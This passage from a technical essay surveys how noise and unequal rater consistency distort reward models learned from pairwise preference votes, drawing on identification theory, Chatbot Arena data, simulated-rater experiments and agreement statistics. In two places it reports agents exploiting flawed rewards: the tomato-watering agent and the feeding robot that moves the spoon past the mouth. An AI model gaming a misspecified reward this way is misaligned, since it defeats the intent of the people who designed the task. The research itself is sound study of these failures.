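| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

Such a trio could arise if B and C were drafts of the same answer, with an obvious mistake in C, while A took a different approach whose advantages were hard to see. In each pair, the majority picks the better answer. But the log-odds around the loop sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no set of scores can fit all three comparisons.

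For votes close to even, σ(z) is approximately 1/2 + z/4. Matching the vote shares is then nearly the same as matching the log-odds by least squares. Set C's score to 0 and call the other two scores x for A and y for B. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, training approximately minimises

(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)².

Setting the derivatives with respect to x and y to zero gives two equations:

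2x − y = 2ε

2y − x = 4ε

The solution is x = 8/3 ε and y = 10/3 ε, so B outranks A. The fit removes the loop's surplus of 5ε by taking 5/3 ε from each step, which turns A's lead of ε over B into a deficit of 2/3 ε.

The approximation does not cause this error, since the exact Bradley-Terry scores at ε = 0.4 are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. The logistic fit matches each answer's total wins. With 100 votes on each pair, A wins 60 against each rival, for a total of 120, while B wins 40 against A and 88 against C, for a total of 128. B ranks first because raters can easily see what is wrong with C.

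The result also depends on how often developers show raters each pair. In the least-squares version, the same raters with the same opinions would produce the correct ranking, with A first, if they compared B with C less than a third as often as they compared each of the other pairs.

### One number, three unknowns

The loop test at least detects some distortions. Correcting them would require splitting each log-odds value into its parts, and Xing proves that choice frequencies cannot do this. Pick any rewards and any non-negative values of β, then set η for each pair to whatever is left over:

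η = log-odds − β × gap.

The earlier vote of 60 out of 100 could come from a near-tie, a large gap with low β, or a default in favour of the worse answer, because all three fit the votes perfectly.

Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because any rewards that put the majority's favourite first in each pair still fit if β is set for each pair to the log-odds divided by the reward gap. In the example above, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit the votes, and so do rewards of 100, 1 and 0. A larger network or a Bayesian prior would not solve the problem, because the votes are equally probable under all these explanations. A prior can favour one of them, but more votes could not correct that choice if it were wrong.

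Economists reached a similar conclusion about ordinary choices. According to *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018), we can learn nothing about preferences from choices without assumptions about the noise. If a person's momentary feeling favours X by 1 on 60% of occasions and Y by 2 on the other 40%, they will choose X more often even though they prefer Y by 0.2 on average.

Hess and Rose argue in *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?* that attempts in choice research to separate differences in consistency from differences in taste are misguided. Their criticism covers the type of model Fiebig and colleagues used.

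Xing's theorem allows β and η to vary without limit. Real raters are probably more regular than that, and most practical methods rely on some such regularity. But the answer then depends on which regularity the researcher assumes, and the votes can't confirm that assumption.

### What low consistency costs

Suppose η is zero and developers only want to know which of two answers is better. Xing shows that the number of labels they need grows with 1/β². The better answer's vote share exceeds one half by about β × gap / 4, and the random error in a share based on n votes is about 1/(2√n). If β is halved, the excess is halved too, so developers need four times as many votes to reduce the error by the same factor.

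For a method to pick the wrong answer at most a fraction α of the time, it needs at least

n = 4(1 − 2α)² / (β² × gap²)

labels. The table uses a slightly tighter version of the bound, for a gap of 1 and an error rate of 5%.

| β | Expected vote share of the better answer | Minimum number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 14 |
| 0.25 | 56.2% | 53 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 325 |

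No method can work with fewer labels than these minimums, and a simple majority vote needs roughly three times as many. If β is zero, no number of labels is enough.

This also undermines a common way to save on labels, asking raters about the pairs where the model predicts an even split. In a standard Bradley-Terry model, those votes are the most informative. However, an even split can also mean that β is close to zero, in which case each vote is nearly random and provides almost no information about quality. Xing concludes that a few comparisons that raters examine properly can be more useful than many that they skim.

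### Loops in Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Xing used a dataset of 57,477 such comparisons to look for loops that don't close, treating each model as a single item with one score across all prompts. After Xing excluded ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, 15,001 votes remained on 74 pairs among 32 models.

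Xing split the log-odds into a part that a set of scores can fit and a cyclic remainder, which made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squares. Some of this remainder is chance, because log-odds estimated from a limited number of votes will almost never sum to exactly zero around a loop. To estimate how much, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and used it to generate 2,000 artificial datasets of the same size. Their average cyclic share was 2.5%, and few had a share as high as the real data's (p = 0.008).

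The excess is small in practical terms. After allowing for sampling noise, using the best single set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, out of a possible one bit. The evidence for the excess also weakens, to p = 0.06, if ties count as half a win for each side.

The attention model predicts more cycles where answers are harder to evaluate. Coding prompts had the largest estimated excess of cycles, with a cyclic share of 8.1% against 4.5% expected from sampling. Creative prompts had 4.1% against 2.9%, and mathematical prompts had no excess. Xing calls this ordering suggestive because the votes are too sparse to test each topic well and the coding result has p = 0.088. The mathematics result also fits the model somewhat poorly, since checking a proof seems no easier than checking a program.

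Xing also cautions that pooling votes from many people and prompts can create cycles even when every voter is attentive. Suppose three equal groups always vote by fixed rankings: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Two thirds of votes then favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each majority has log-odds of 0.69, so the loop sums to 2.08. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these vote shares to show that a single reward can fail even when the network distinguishes all the answers perfectly.

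Raters who agree on quality but differ in consistency have the same effect. In the earlier pool, where half the raters had β = 1 and half had β = 0.5, a quality gap of 2 gave a margin of 1.42 and a gap of 4 gave 2.61. Two steps of 1.42 add up to 2.84 rather than 2.61, so the loop doesn't close, even though no pair was harder to judge than any other. Xing's test is good evidence against a single score per model, but it can't show that limited attention is the cause.

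Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran a more specific test on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. They classified each pair of models by family relationship without using the votes, and gave each kind of relationship its own multiplier on the score gap, with unrelated models fixed at 1. The multiplier was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, the larger Llama 3 model won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller one, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

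Bakshi and colleagues treat this finding as evidence against the attention account, which they think predicts less decisive votes between models that are hard to tell apart. But Xing's equation allows β to be high for near-copies, which might happen if their few differences stand out. The finding seems to refute a guess about which pairs have low β rather than Xing's model itself. Bakshi and colleagues also acknowledge that differences between voters could produce the same pattern. The multiplier for versions of the same model falls from 1.37 to 1.21 when the analysis includes ties.

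Multipliers of this size would rarely reverse a ranking. Suppose B and C in the earlier trio are near-copies with a multiplier of 1.37, and A's two comparisons share the same β. The least-squares fit then puts B above A only if A's true lead over B is less than about an eighth of B's lead over C. It is also unclear whether single answers behave like whole models. In human comparisons of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs written by the same model, but not when they used only the training portion of the data.

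### What could break the tie

Bakshi and colleagues could estimate their multipliers only because they assumed that votes on all unrelated pairs are equally consistent. More generally, if there are no defaults and a rater has the same β on two pairs, the ratio of the log-odds equals the ratio of the gaps. Methods that fit each rater's consistency jointly with the rewards typically assume instead that raters share the same gaps. But to compare tax law with cookery using the ratio of the log-odds, developers would have to assume that β is equal on both, which is in doubt.

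Repeated questions can't separate η, β and the gap by themselves. If developers already know the gap, however, they can work out β from the votes on repeated questions. They might know it because they planted an error of known severity in one answer, though this works only if raters notice planted errors as often as natural ones.

Absolute ratings measure the quality gap between two answers and the noise in the same units. Suppose a rater scores two answers several times on a 100-point scale. Averages of 52 and 50 with a typical scatter of 3 points suggest that the answers are close in quality, while averages of 60 and 50 with a scatter of 15 suggest a larger gap obscured by noise. In both cases the better answer would get the higher score about 68% of the time, so comparisons alone could not distinguish them. Using ratings this way assumes that a point means the same on every topic and that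 errors average out. The second assumption fails near the ends of the scale and for errors that raters share.

Asking raters to pick the best of three answers also adds information. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which the values people place on answers vary together according to a normal distribution. It proves that best-of-three choices can reveal the pattern of noise even when all the answers are equally good on average, a case where pairwise votes can't because every pair splits evenly whatever the pattern. The overall scale of the values is still set by convention, so the method can show which pairs within a set are noisier than others, but not whether raters are noisier on one prompt than on another judged separately.

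Economists can also fix the scale of utility with gambles. If someone weighs outcomes by their probabilities and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, they value B halfway between A and C. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that choices between sufficiently varied lotteries with known odds determine both utilities and sensitivity, the equivalent of β. Using this method for human feedback would require raters to choose between gambles on chatbot answers, which would be an odd task.

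Response times are easier to collect. In the diffusion model from psychology, a rater accumulates noisy evidence at a rate equal to the gap and decides when the total reaches a threshold, a, in favour of either answer. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the standard formulas:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(2a × gap)

mean decision time = (a / gap) × tanh(a × gap)

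The threshold a represents the rater's caution, and β is 2a. The votes alone give only a × gap. If we count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the average vote divided by the average time equals gap / a, so votes and times together determine both a and the gap. For example, a cautious rater with a = 1 and a gap of 0.2 picks the better answer 60% of the time, and so does a hasty rater with a = 0.1 and a gap of 2, but the hasty rater decides 100 times faster on average.

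Response times separate weak preference from haste, but not from a large difference between two responses that is hard to see. Evidence about such a difference accumulates slowly, so in the diffusion model the votes and times are the same as for a small difference that is easy to see.

Xing is more optimistic about response times because of an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Individual consistency varied by a factor of six. The choices carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was (0.0001 bits per judgement), while response times carried 0.035 bits. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. But the participants could see everything relevant at a glance. A rater who misses a false step in a long argument has no reason to answer faster than one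 comparing two equally good answers.

Response times can still help show which option a person prefers. In the example where a person chooses X 60% of the time but on average prefers Y, the choices of Y come from stronger feelings and should be faster. Assuming only that stronger momentary preferences lead to faster choices, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if the choices of Y are not too fast compared with those of X, the person must like X at least as much as Y, whatever the shape of the noise. But if fluent prose quickly persuades raters, a shared error will look like a real preference in their response times.

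Response times are also harder to interpret for long answers, because much of the time is spent reading. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* assumes that the time before deliberation starts is constant and known, but Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that for language tasks it may depend on the text. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those by one rater. They assume only that faster choices within a group reflect stronger preferences. This makes the times more trustworthy, but it discards the comparisons between raters and topics that developers would need to measure unequal noise.

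## Experiments with simulated raters of known reliability

A simulated rater is a program that compares two options using the true reward and errs at a chosen rate, so researchers can measure the errors in the learned reward. Most of these experiments use simulated robots instead of chatbots. The program compares two clips of movement, a reward model learns from the votes, and an agent (the software controlling the robot) trains to maximise the learned reward. Researchers usually judge the result by the agent's return, which is the total true reward it collects in one attempt. A low return could result from compressed margins, a wrong ordering or too few reliable votes, and the return alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

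### The same noise everywhere

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran one of the few experiments on language models. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They made 300,000 comparisons from its scores for 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and trained much smaller reward models on them. In the noiseless version, the answer with the higher true reward always won. In the noisy version, it won with probability σ(gap), as with β = 1 raters. This changed 33.6% of the labels, which is the error rate β = 1 raters would have if the two answers in every pair differed by about 0.7 in true reward.

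The small models then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Aouad and colleagues' theory predicts that, with or without label noise, the highest true reward reached this way grows with √(log M), where M is the number of labels. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation between dataset sizes without noise and 95.1% with it. For the next size up, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. The researchers suspect that the fit is worse with noise because it takes more noisy labels for the errors to average out.

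The trend therefore held under a great deal of equal noise. But each curve had its own starting level and slope, so a good fit doesn't show how much the noise reduced the reward. The experiment also can't show compression. Labels that always favour the better answer give only the order of two answers. Votes at β = 1 also carry information about the size of the gap, so the "noisy" labels are the ones that suit the Bradley-Terry model. When Aouad and colleagues plotted the small models' scores, they divided them by each model's own standard deviation, which would hide any uniform shrinkage. They also pooled coding, mathematics and creative writing, so topics where the noise had a larger effect would not stand out.

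Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, varied the amount of noise directly. Their agent has to water tomatoes on a small grid, but its hand-written reward is flawed because all the tomatoes look watered when the agent visits a sprinkler. Their method learns a correction to this reward from a simulated rater's comparisons. The agent's return fell when they doubled the rater's "temperature", which is the same as lowering β from 1 to 0.5. At the higher temperature, the rater judged a pair correctly only 75% of the time if it had previously done so 90% of the time. Raising the temperature by a tenth had no visible effect.

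In theory, halving every margin leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Return probably fell because data was limited, since halving β quadruples the number of votes needed to tell two options apart. The method also penalises large corrections, so weaker votes may have left part of the original flaw in place. The test covers one toy environment and measures only return.

### Teachers with different expertise

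Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, made an early attempt to let β depend on the question. They simulated four teachers, each most consistent in one region of the robot's possible movements and less consistent further away. The learning method, PEBBLE, treated all votes alike. They compared sending each question to a random teacher with sending it to the teacher with the highest β for that question. The table gives average returns over five runs, with standard deviations; the maximum return is 1,000.

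| Who answers | Balancing a pole on a cart | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| A random teacher | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| The most expert teacher | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The improvement in walking is much larger than the variation between runs. The evidence for pole balancing is weaker because the results varied so much.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of unequal noise, because sending questions to experts also raises average consistency. Daniels-Koch and Freedman had set the teachers' ranges using a teacher with the same β everywhere, equal to the lowest β that any region's best expert has there. That β was enough to train a near-optimal agent, and random teachers often fall below it. A fairer comparison would have used an equal-noise teacher with the same average β as the random teachers, but the experiment didn't include one.

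No teacher was reliable on questions that compared movements from two different regions, so the researchers tried asking mainly about similar movements. With expert teachers, this raised the walking return from 890 to 950 but lowered the pole-balancing return from 756 to 580, possibly because questions about similar movements are often uninformative. Mixing similar pairs with pairs on which the reward model was unsure gave returns of 939 for walking and 794 for pole-balancing. Later work on unreliable experts, such as *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), often assigns each rater a single reliability, which leaves out how a rater's reliability varies between questions.

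### The same number of errors in different places

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to isolating inequality. They flipped 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the labels and varied which pairs the errors fell on. In the baseline, every pair was equally likely to have its label flipped. In eight other conditions, the errors clustered on certain kinds of pair. The learning method was RIME, which is designed to detect and repair wrong labels. These are some of the average returns when 30% of labels were wrong:

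| Where the errors fall | Walker | Half-cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| On random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| On similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| On movements that differ in motor force | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| On pairs the reward model scores almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| On pairs that are both similar and scored almost equally | 369 | 295 | 156 |

All four clustered patterns did more damage than random errors for the half-cheetah and the quadruped, but none did for the walker. Across all eight patterns, four noise levels and three robots, clustered errors gave a lower return than random ones in 65 of 96 comparisons, and they did so in about four fifths of the comparisons on three robot-arm tasks. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the standard deviations behind the table range from about 70 to 230, so many of the individual differences could be chance.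 The researchers also chose a setting for one of the patterns after trying several, which may exaggerate that pattern's harm.

RIME itself causes part of the damage. It treats labels as suspect when they contradict the reward model's current predictions, so it misses errors on pairs where the model has no firm prediction. At least one of three methods that don't try to filter noise beat RIME in 94% of the half-cheetah conditions, 63% of the walker conditions and 56% of the quadruped conditions. A method built for equal noise can therefore perform worse than no protection when the noise is unequal.

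These results are also weaker evidence about compression than they might seem. In the condition based on the reward model's scores, Li and colleagues flipped every label below a threshold and none above it. At an overall error rate of 30%, the flip rate was therefore 100% for three tenths of the labels and zero for the rest. Errors that frequent reverse margins instead of shrinking them, whereas a hurried rater who guesses on hard questions has a flip rate of only 50%.

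The distribution of errors can matter more than their number. Li and colleagues also used image-reading AI models as raters. On a pole-balancing task, the smallest model mislabelled 45.8% of pairs, yet the agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors fell at random. Most of the model's mistakes concerned nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little harm. The advantage disappeared with a larger model that made 7% errors, whose agent reached −158, compared with −22 with random errors, although this was a single run.

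The language-model experiments in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) support the same conclusion. The paper's labels record which of two preferences is stronger. Flipping labels at random made the trained model's answers steadily worse, but the method still performed well when most of the flips were between preferences of similar strength. Concentrated noise therefore seems to do little harm when it falls on near-ties, but more when wrong votes hide real differences.

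### Accurate reward models and failing agents

Developers commonly test how often a reward model correctly predicts votes it hasn't seen. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that this test can miss the damage from noise. They trained reward models for simulated robots that reach for a target, feed a patient or scratch an itch, and compared a perfect rater with several imperfect ones. These included one with β = 1, one that made random mistakes on 10% of pairs, and one that skipped pairs in which both clips were bad.

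The reward models trained with the β = 1 rater and with the rater who skipped pairs were at least as accurate on test pairs as those trained with the perfect rater, but the agents performed far worse. The β = 1 rater mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs, because most clips differed greatly in quality. Adding more noisy comparisons seemed to make the agents worse still, even though the share of wrong labels barely changed.

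Even when its reward model was trained on perfect labels, the feeding robot's agent succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for an agent trained on the true reward. The reward model predicted 97.6% of test votes correctly. In nearly all the training clips, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so the model learned to reward movement towards the back of the head. That is correct only until the spoon passes the mouth. The spoon rarely passed the mouth in the test clips, but the agent moved it there to maximise the reward.

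Tien and colleagues then measured how far the learned rewards were from the true one, using a distance on which zero means a perfect match. For the feeding robot, they measured it both on clips like those in training and on the situations the trained agent actually entered:

| Rater | Distance on training-like clips | Distance where the agent went |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| β = 1 | 0.136 | 0.164 |

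Noise made the reward look better where a developer would test it but worse where the agent used it. The differences are small and come from three runs on one task, but they are the most direct evidence in these experiments that planted noise distorts the reward itself. The distance measure ignores overall scale, so uniform compression cannot explain the result. The reward model must have scored some situations too high or too low relative to others.

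The β = 1 rater was equally consistent on every pair, so this kind of error does not require unequal consistency. In theory, with unlimited data, a uniformly low β should only compress the learned rewards. With limited data, the reward model can fit the votes using features that merely accompany good behaviour, and noise apparently makes it harder to rule these out.

### Whether the margins shrink

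Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied margins directly in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, but added no artificial noise. Their theory concerns what they call "weight bias", where "weight" means how much an outcome counts in the training loss, not how much accuracy or fluency affects a reward model's score. If 60% of raters would choose A, the ideal loss gives a win for A a weight of 0.6 and a win for B a weight of 0.4. A dataset with one vote per pair instead gives the recorded winner a weight of 1.

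Let p be the probability that raters choose the recorded winner. Lin and colleagues show that the squared mismatch between the two losses is proportional to

Var(p) + (mean of p − 1)².

This mismatch is smallest when p is close to 1 on every pair, so they recommend training on pairs with large and similar gaps. But the formula treats the recorded winner as the answer most raters would choose. If each vote is a random draw and 60% of raters prefer A, B will win about 40 of every 100 comparisons, and the weights will average out to 0.6 and 0.4. The mismatch on a single pair is therefore sampling error, which more data reduces, and does not establish a systematic bias.

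Their experiment used HH-RLHF, a public set of human votes on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model, discarded the pairs to which it gave the smallest margins, and trained new models on the rest. The new models picked the recorded winner about as often as before but gave it a higher average probability, which implies larger margins overall. Language models trained against them also improved: with the 60% of pairs that had the largest margins, Llama-2-7B's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers in 89.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, up from 80.1% with all the data.

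We'd expect larger margins if the discarded pairs were noisy and had been compressing the margins on the rest, but also if they were true near-ties, since a model trained without close votes will overestimate how lopsided votes are. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each, and it was more consistent on pairs with larger margins, which fits both explanations.

A clean test of compression would plant different amounts of noise in different topics, keep the average fixed and measure the margins. Suppose half the comparisons concern tax law and half cookery, every true gap is 2, and 20% of all labels are flipped. If the network can recognise the topics, unlimited data would give these margins:

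| Flip rate on tax law | Flip rate on cookery | Tax-law margin | Cookery margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 35% | 5% | 0.47 | 1.68 |

None of the experiments above did this. Li and colleagues held the overall error rate fixed but varied where the errors fell within a single task, and they mainly measured return. Daniels-Koch and Freedman varied consistency by region without holding its average fixed.

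The nearest equivalent is a regression simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), in which annotators label a yes-or-no outcome for a treated and an untreated group. One annotator misses more of the true "yes" cases in the treated group than in the untreated group and is 93.6% accurate overall. Another misses 3% of them in the treated group and 30% in the untreated group, and is 93.8% accurate. The first annotator's errors make the treatment look less effective than it is, and the second's make it look more effective, so annotators with almost the same overall accuracy can produce opposite biases. The simulation supports the general mechanism, but it has no reward model, and its annotators never mislabel a "no" as a "yes".

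### What simulated raters leave out

A simulation can show what would happen if raters were less consistent on tax law than on cookery, but not whether real raters are. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that they defined their simulated teachers' expertise by hand, and suggest replacing them with real specialists.

Most simulated raters also follow nearly the same formula that the reward model assumes, but real people may judge differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people comparing short clips respond more to regret (how much worse the agent did than it could have) than to the reward it collected. A robot that starts in a hopeless position and makes the best of it collects little reward but has no regret. The researchers still generated votes from total reward, because regret was too hard to compute in their environments. If people judge by regret, a reward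 model that assumes they judge by total reward could learn the wrong rewards even from perfectly consistent votes.

Simulated errors are also usually independent, whereas human raters share some of their errors. Li and colleagues' clustered errors are a partial exception, but the researchers chose the clusters themselves. Each simulation also has one true reward, so its raters disagree only when some of them make mistakes. Any method that treats every minority vote as an error will therefore look better in such a test than it would with people who want different things.

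## How much noise differs across topics and raters in real data

The size of the bias depends on how unequal the noise is. Researchers measure noise by asking the same person twice, comparing different people's answers to the same question, or checking answers against a trusted label. Each method misses some kinds of error, which explains several apparent contradictions in the evidence.

### What each method detects

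*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling errors into those caused by the item, by a rater's lasting characteristics, and by passing circumstances such as tiredness. In its examples, annotators judge whether claims are true. One annotator correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, but later rejects the same claim. Asking twice reveals this error. Another annotator, who lacks medical knowledge, rejects a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures both times. Comparing these answers with those of a better-informed annotator reveals the error, but asking twice does not. If an ambiguous claim misleads both annotators in the same way, only a trusted label can reveal the mistake.

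| Source of variation | Asking the same rater twice | Comparing raters | Checking against a trusted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary lapses | Detects them | Detects them | Detects them |
| One rater's lasting bias or ignorance | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| An error that all raters share | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it, if the label is right |
| Raters wanting different things | Correctly ignores it | Counts it as noise | Counts the minority as wrong |

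### Agreement by topic

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct figures on topics. Its dataset contains 5,651 comparisons between long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, judged each pair independently. The experts rotated across queries, so differences between topics are unlikely to come from differences between experts.

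Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, and kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 0 for coin-tossers and 1 for perfect agreement. For the whole dataset it was 0.428.

We can convert kappa into the probability q that a single expert picks the better report. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability q² + (1 − q)² if their errors are independent. If the better report is equally likely to be in either position, chance agreement is one half, and therefore

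κ = 2(q² + (1 − q)²) − 1 = (2q − 1)².

A reward model trained on single votes would learn a margin equal to the log-odds of q. The table shows this margin for the topics for which Lv and colleagues give figures.

| Topic | Kappa | Implied accuracy of one expert | Implied reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 85.5% | 1.77 |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 84.5% | 1.70 |
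| All topics | 0.428 | 82.7% | 1.57 |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 80.5% | 1.41 |
| Arts | 0.348 | 79.5% | 1.36 |

If the true gaps were the same in both topics, arts margins would be about three-quarters as large as law margins. Recording one law vote in twelve backwards would shrink law margins by about the same proportion. Lv and colleagues used the three experts' majority vote as the label, which raises the implied margins to 2.80 for law and 2.10 for arts but leaves the ratio at three-quarters.

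This inequality is moderate. In the earlier example, halving the value of accuracy put the charming, inaccurate answer above the accurate, brusque one. Cutting it by a quarter would have left the accurate answer ahead, and would reverse the order only for pairs of answers with closer scores.

The kappas for law and arts differ by 0.155, which is probably too much to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the overall kappa runs from 0.412 to 0.444. The interval for a topic with a tenth of the comparisons would extend about 0.05 either side of its kappa.

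### What breaks the conversion

The assumption that true quality gaps are equal across topics is the most doubtful. Two reports on painting may be closer in quality than two reports on contract law, in which case the smaller margin is correct. The experts may also have different tastes in art, and Lv and colleagues describe arts and daily life as inherently subjective. We cannot use agreement rates to distinguish these possibilities from careless judgement (see the earlier section on identification).

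Lv and colleagues wanted difficult comparisons, so before the experts saw any reports, they removed those with obvious errors or poor organisation and kept the two best for each query. Experts would probably agree more often on unfiltered pairs. If the AI systems wrote bad law reports more often than bad arts reports, the filter could also have made the difference in quality between paired reports larger in one topic than in the other.

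When raters make the same errors, the formula overestimates their accuracy. If every expert chose the longer report, kappa would be 1, and the formula would give an accuracy of 100% regardless of the quality of the reports.

The formula also assumes that an expert is equally accurate on every pair. The same kappa would result if experts were certain about 43% of the pairs and guessed at random on the rest, but their average accuracy would be 71.4% instead of 82.7%. Three votes per pair can't distinguish these cases, because with only two options the share of unanimous pairs follows from the rate at which two experts agree.

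This affects how to judge models trained on the data. Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper bound on a model's accuracy, and conclude that most of their own model's errors, at 65.7% accuracy, come from ambiguous pairs. That is right if experts choose at random on more than half the pairs. But if experts are 82.7% accurate on every pair, a perfect model would match their majority vote 92% of the time, and most of their model's errors would be real mistakes.

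### Why another dataset shows almost no difference

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report nearly the same kappa for three of the four types of task in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. Kappa was 0.896 for general questions, 0.894 for science and engineering, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for tasks in languages other than English. The raters for all types except general questions had relevant degrees, work experience or language skills.

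These figures cover only the votes that survived a filter. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to one another and discarded the pair if these differed by more than 2 points. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements far more than small ones. Given how widely the final scores vary, the filter alone guarantees a kappa of at least about 0.65. The original votes could therefore have been much noisier on code than on general questions without a visible difference in these figures.

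The filter may still help a reward model, which is not trained on the discarded votes. But it removes genuine disagreement along with errors, and it removes the most pairs where disagreement is highest.

The lower kappa for other languages doesn't seem to reflect more disagreement. Kappa compares the disagreement between raters with the overall spread of their ratings, and the ratings in this group were less extreme, with a standard deviation of 1.70 against 2.04 for general questions. The average squared difference between two ratings of the same pair, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.9 in both groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ratings were less extreme either because a different company supplied these raters and may have trained them differently, or because the prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality.

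### Harmlessness and helpfulness

Most chatbot answers have no trusted label that could reveal errors raters share. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used eight leading reward models as a substitute and compared their choices with the human votes in HH-RLHF. On 39% of the harmlessness pairs, at most three of the eight models agreed with the human vote, compared with 21% of the helpfulness pairs. By this measure, the harmlessness votes are much noisier.

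However, when Yeh and colleagues asked three annotators to judge 160 of the pairs again, the annotators agreed with one another more on harmlessness than on helpfulness. The researchers explain that the new annotators could answer "both are bad" and often did so for harmlessness, whereas the original raters and the reward models had to pick a winner. People may all agree that two answers are unacceptable and still choose almost at random when forced to pick one. A small reward margin would then be correct, although the scores would not show that both answers are bad.

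Reward models are also a questionable way to measure noise, because they were trained on earlier preference data and may reproduce its errors, including any tendency to under-reward good answers on noisy topics. The new annotations are somewhat reassuring, since the annotators agreed with the original vote more often when more of the eight models did. Where all eight models and most of the annotators disagreed with the original vote, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of the cases to plain labelling mistakes.

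### Clearer instructions

Part of the noise comes from the instructions rather than the topic or the rater. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired experts to judge AI answers to questions about images. In pilot rounds, some experts marked answers wrong over ambiguous details, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then told them to look only for major errors and omissions, and explained what counted as a major error in perception, reasoning or knowledge.

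The share of answers on which all three experts agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. When experts compared two answers and could call them about equal, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. If correct and incorrect answers were equally common, the first increase would mean that kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.67 and a single expert's accuracy rose from about 85% to 91%. The log-odds of a correct judgement would rise by about a third, slightly more than the difference between arts and law in the research-report data.

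Two topics can therefore differ in noise simply because one has a better rating guide. But higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better measurement. The new instructions narrowed the question, and experts who ignore minor errors will agree more often even if some of those errors matter to users.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who gave different ratings to the same thing. Their two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, both use a 100-point scale. Liu, Shi and Sun describe PRISM as covering 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are.

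In 44 cases in PRISM, the same rater gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. One rater scored a greeting at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 91 and then 50 to an answer that only repeated the user's words.

These cases prove that such noise exists, but not how common it is. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because their scores differed widely, and don't report how many identical exchanges received similar scores. The cases also can't show which topics are noisiest. Eighteen of the 44 were greetings, thanks and similar small talk, but small talk is also the most likely to recur word for word.

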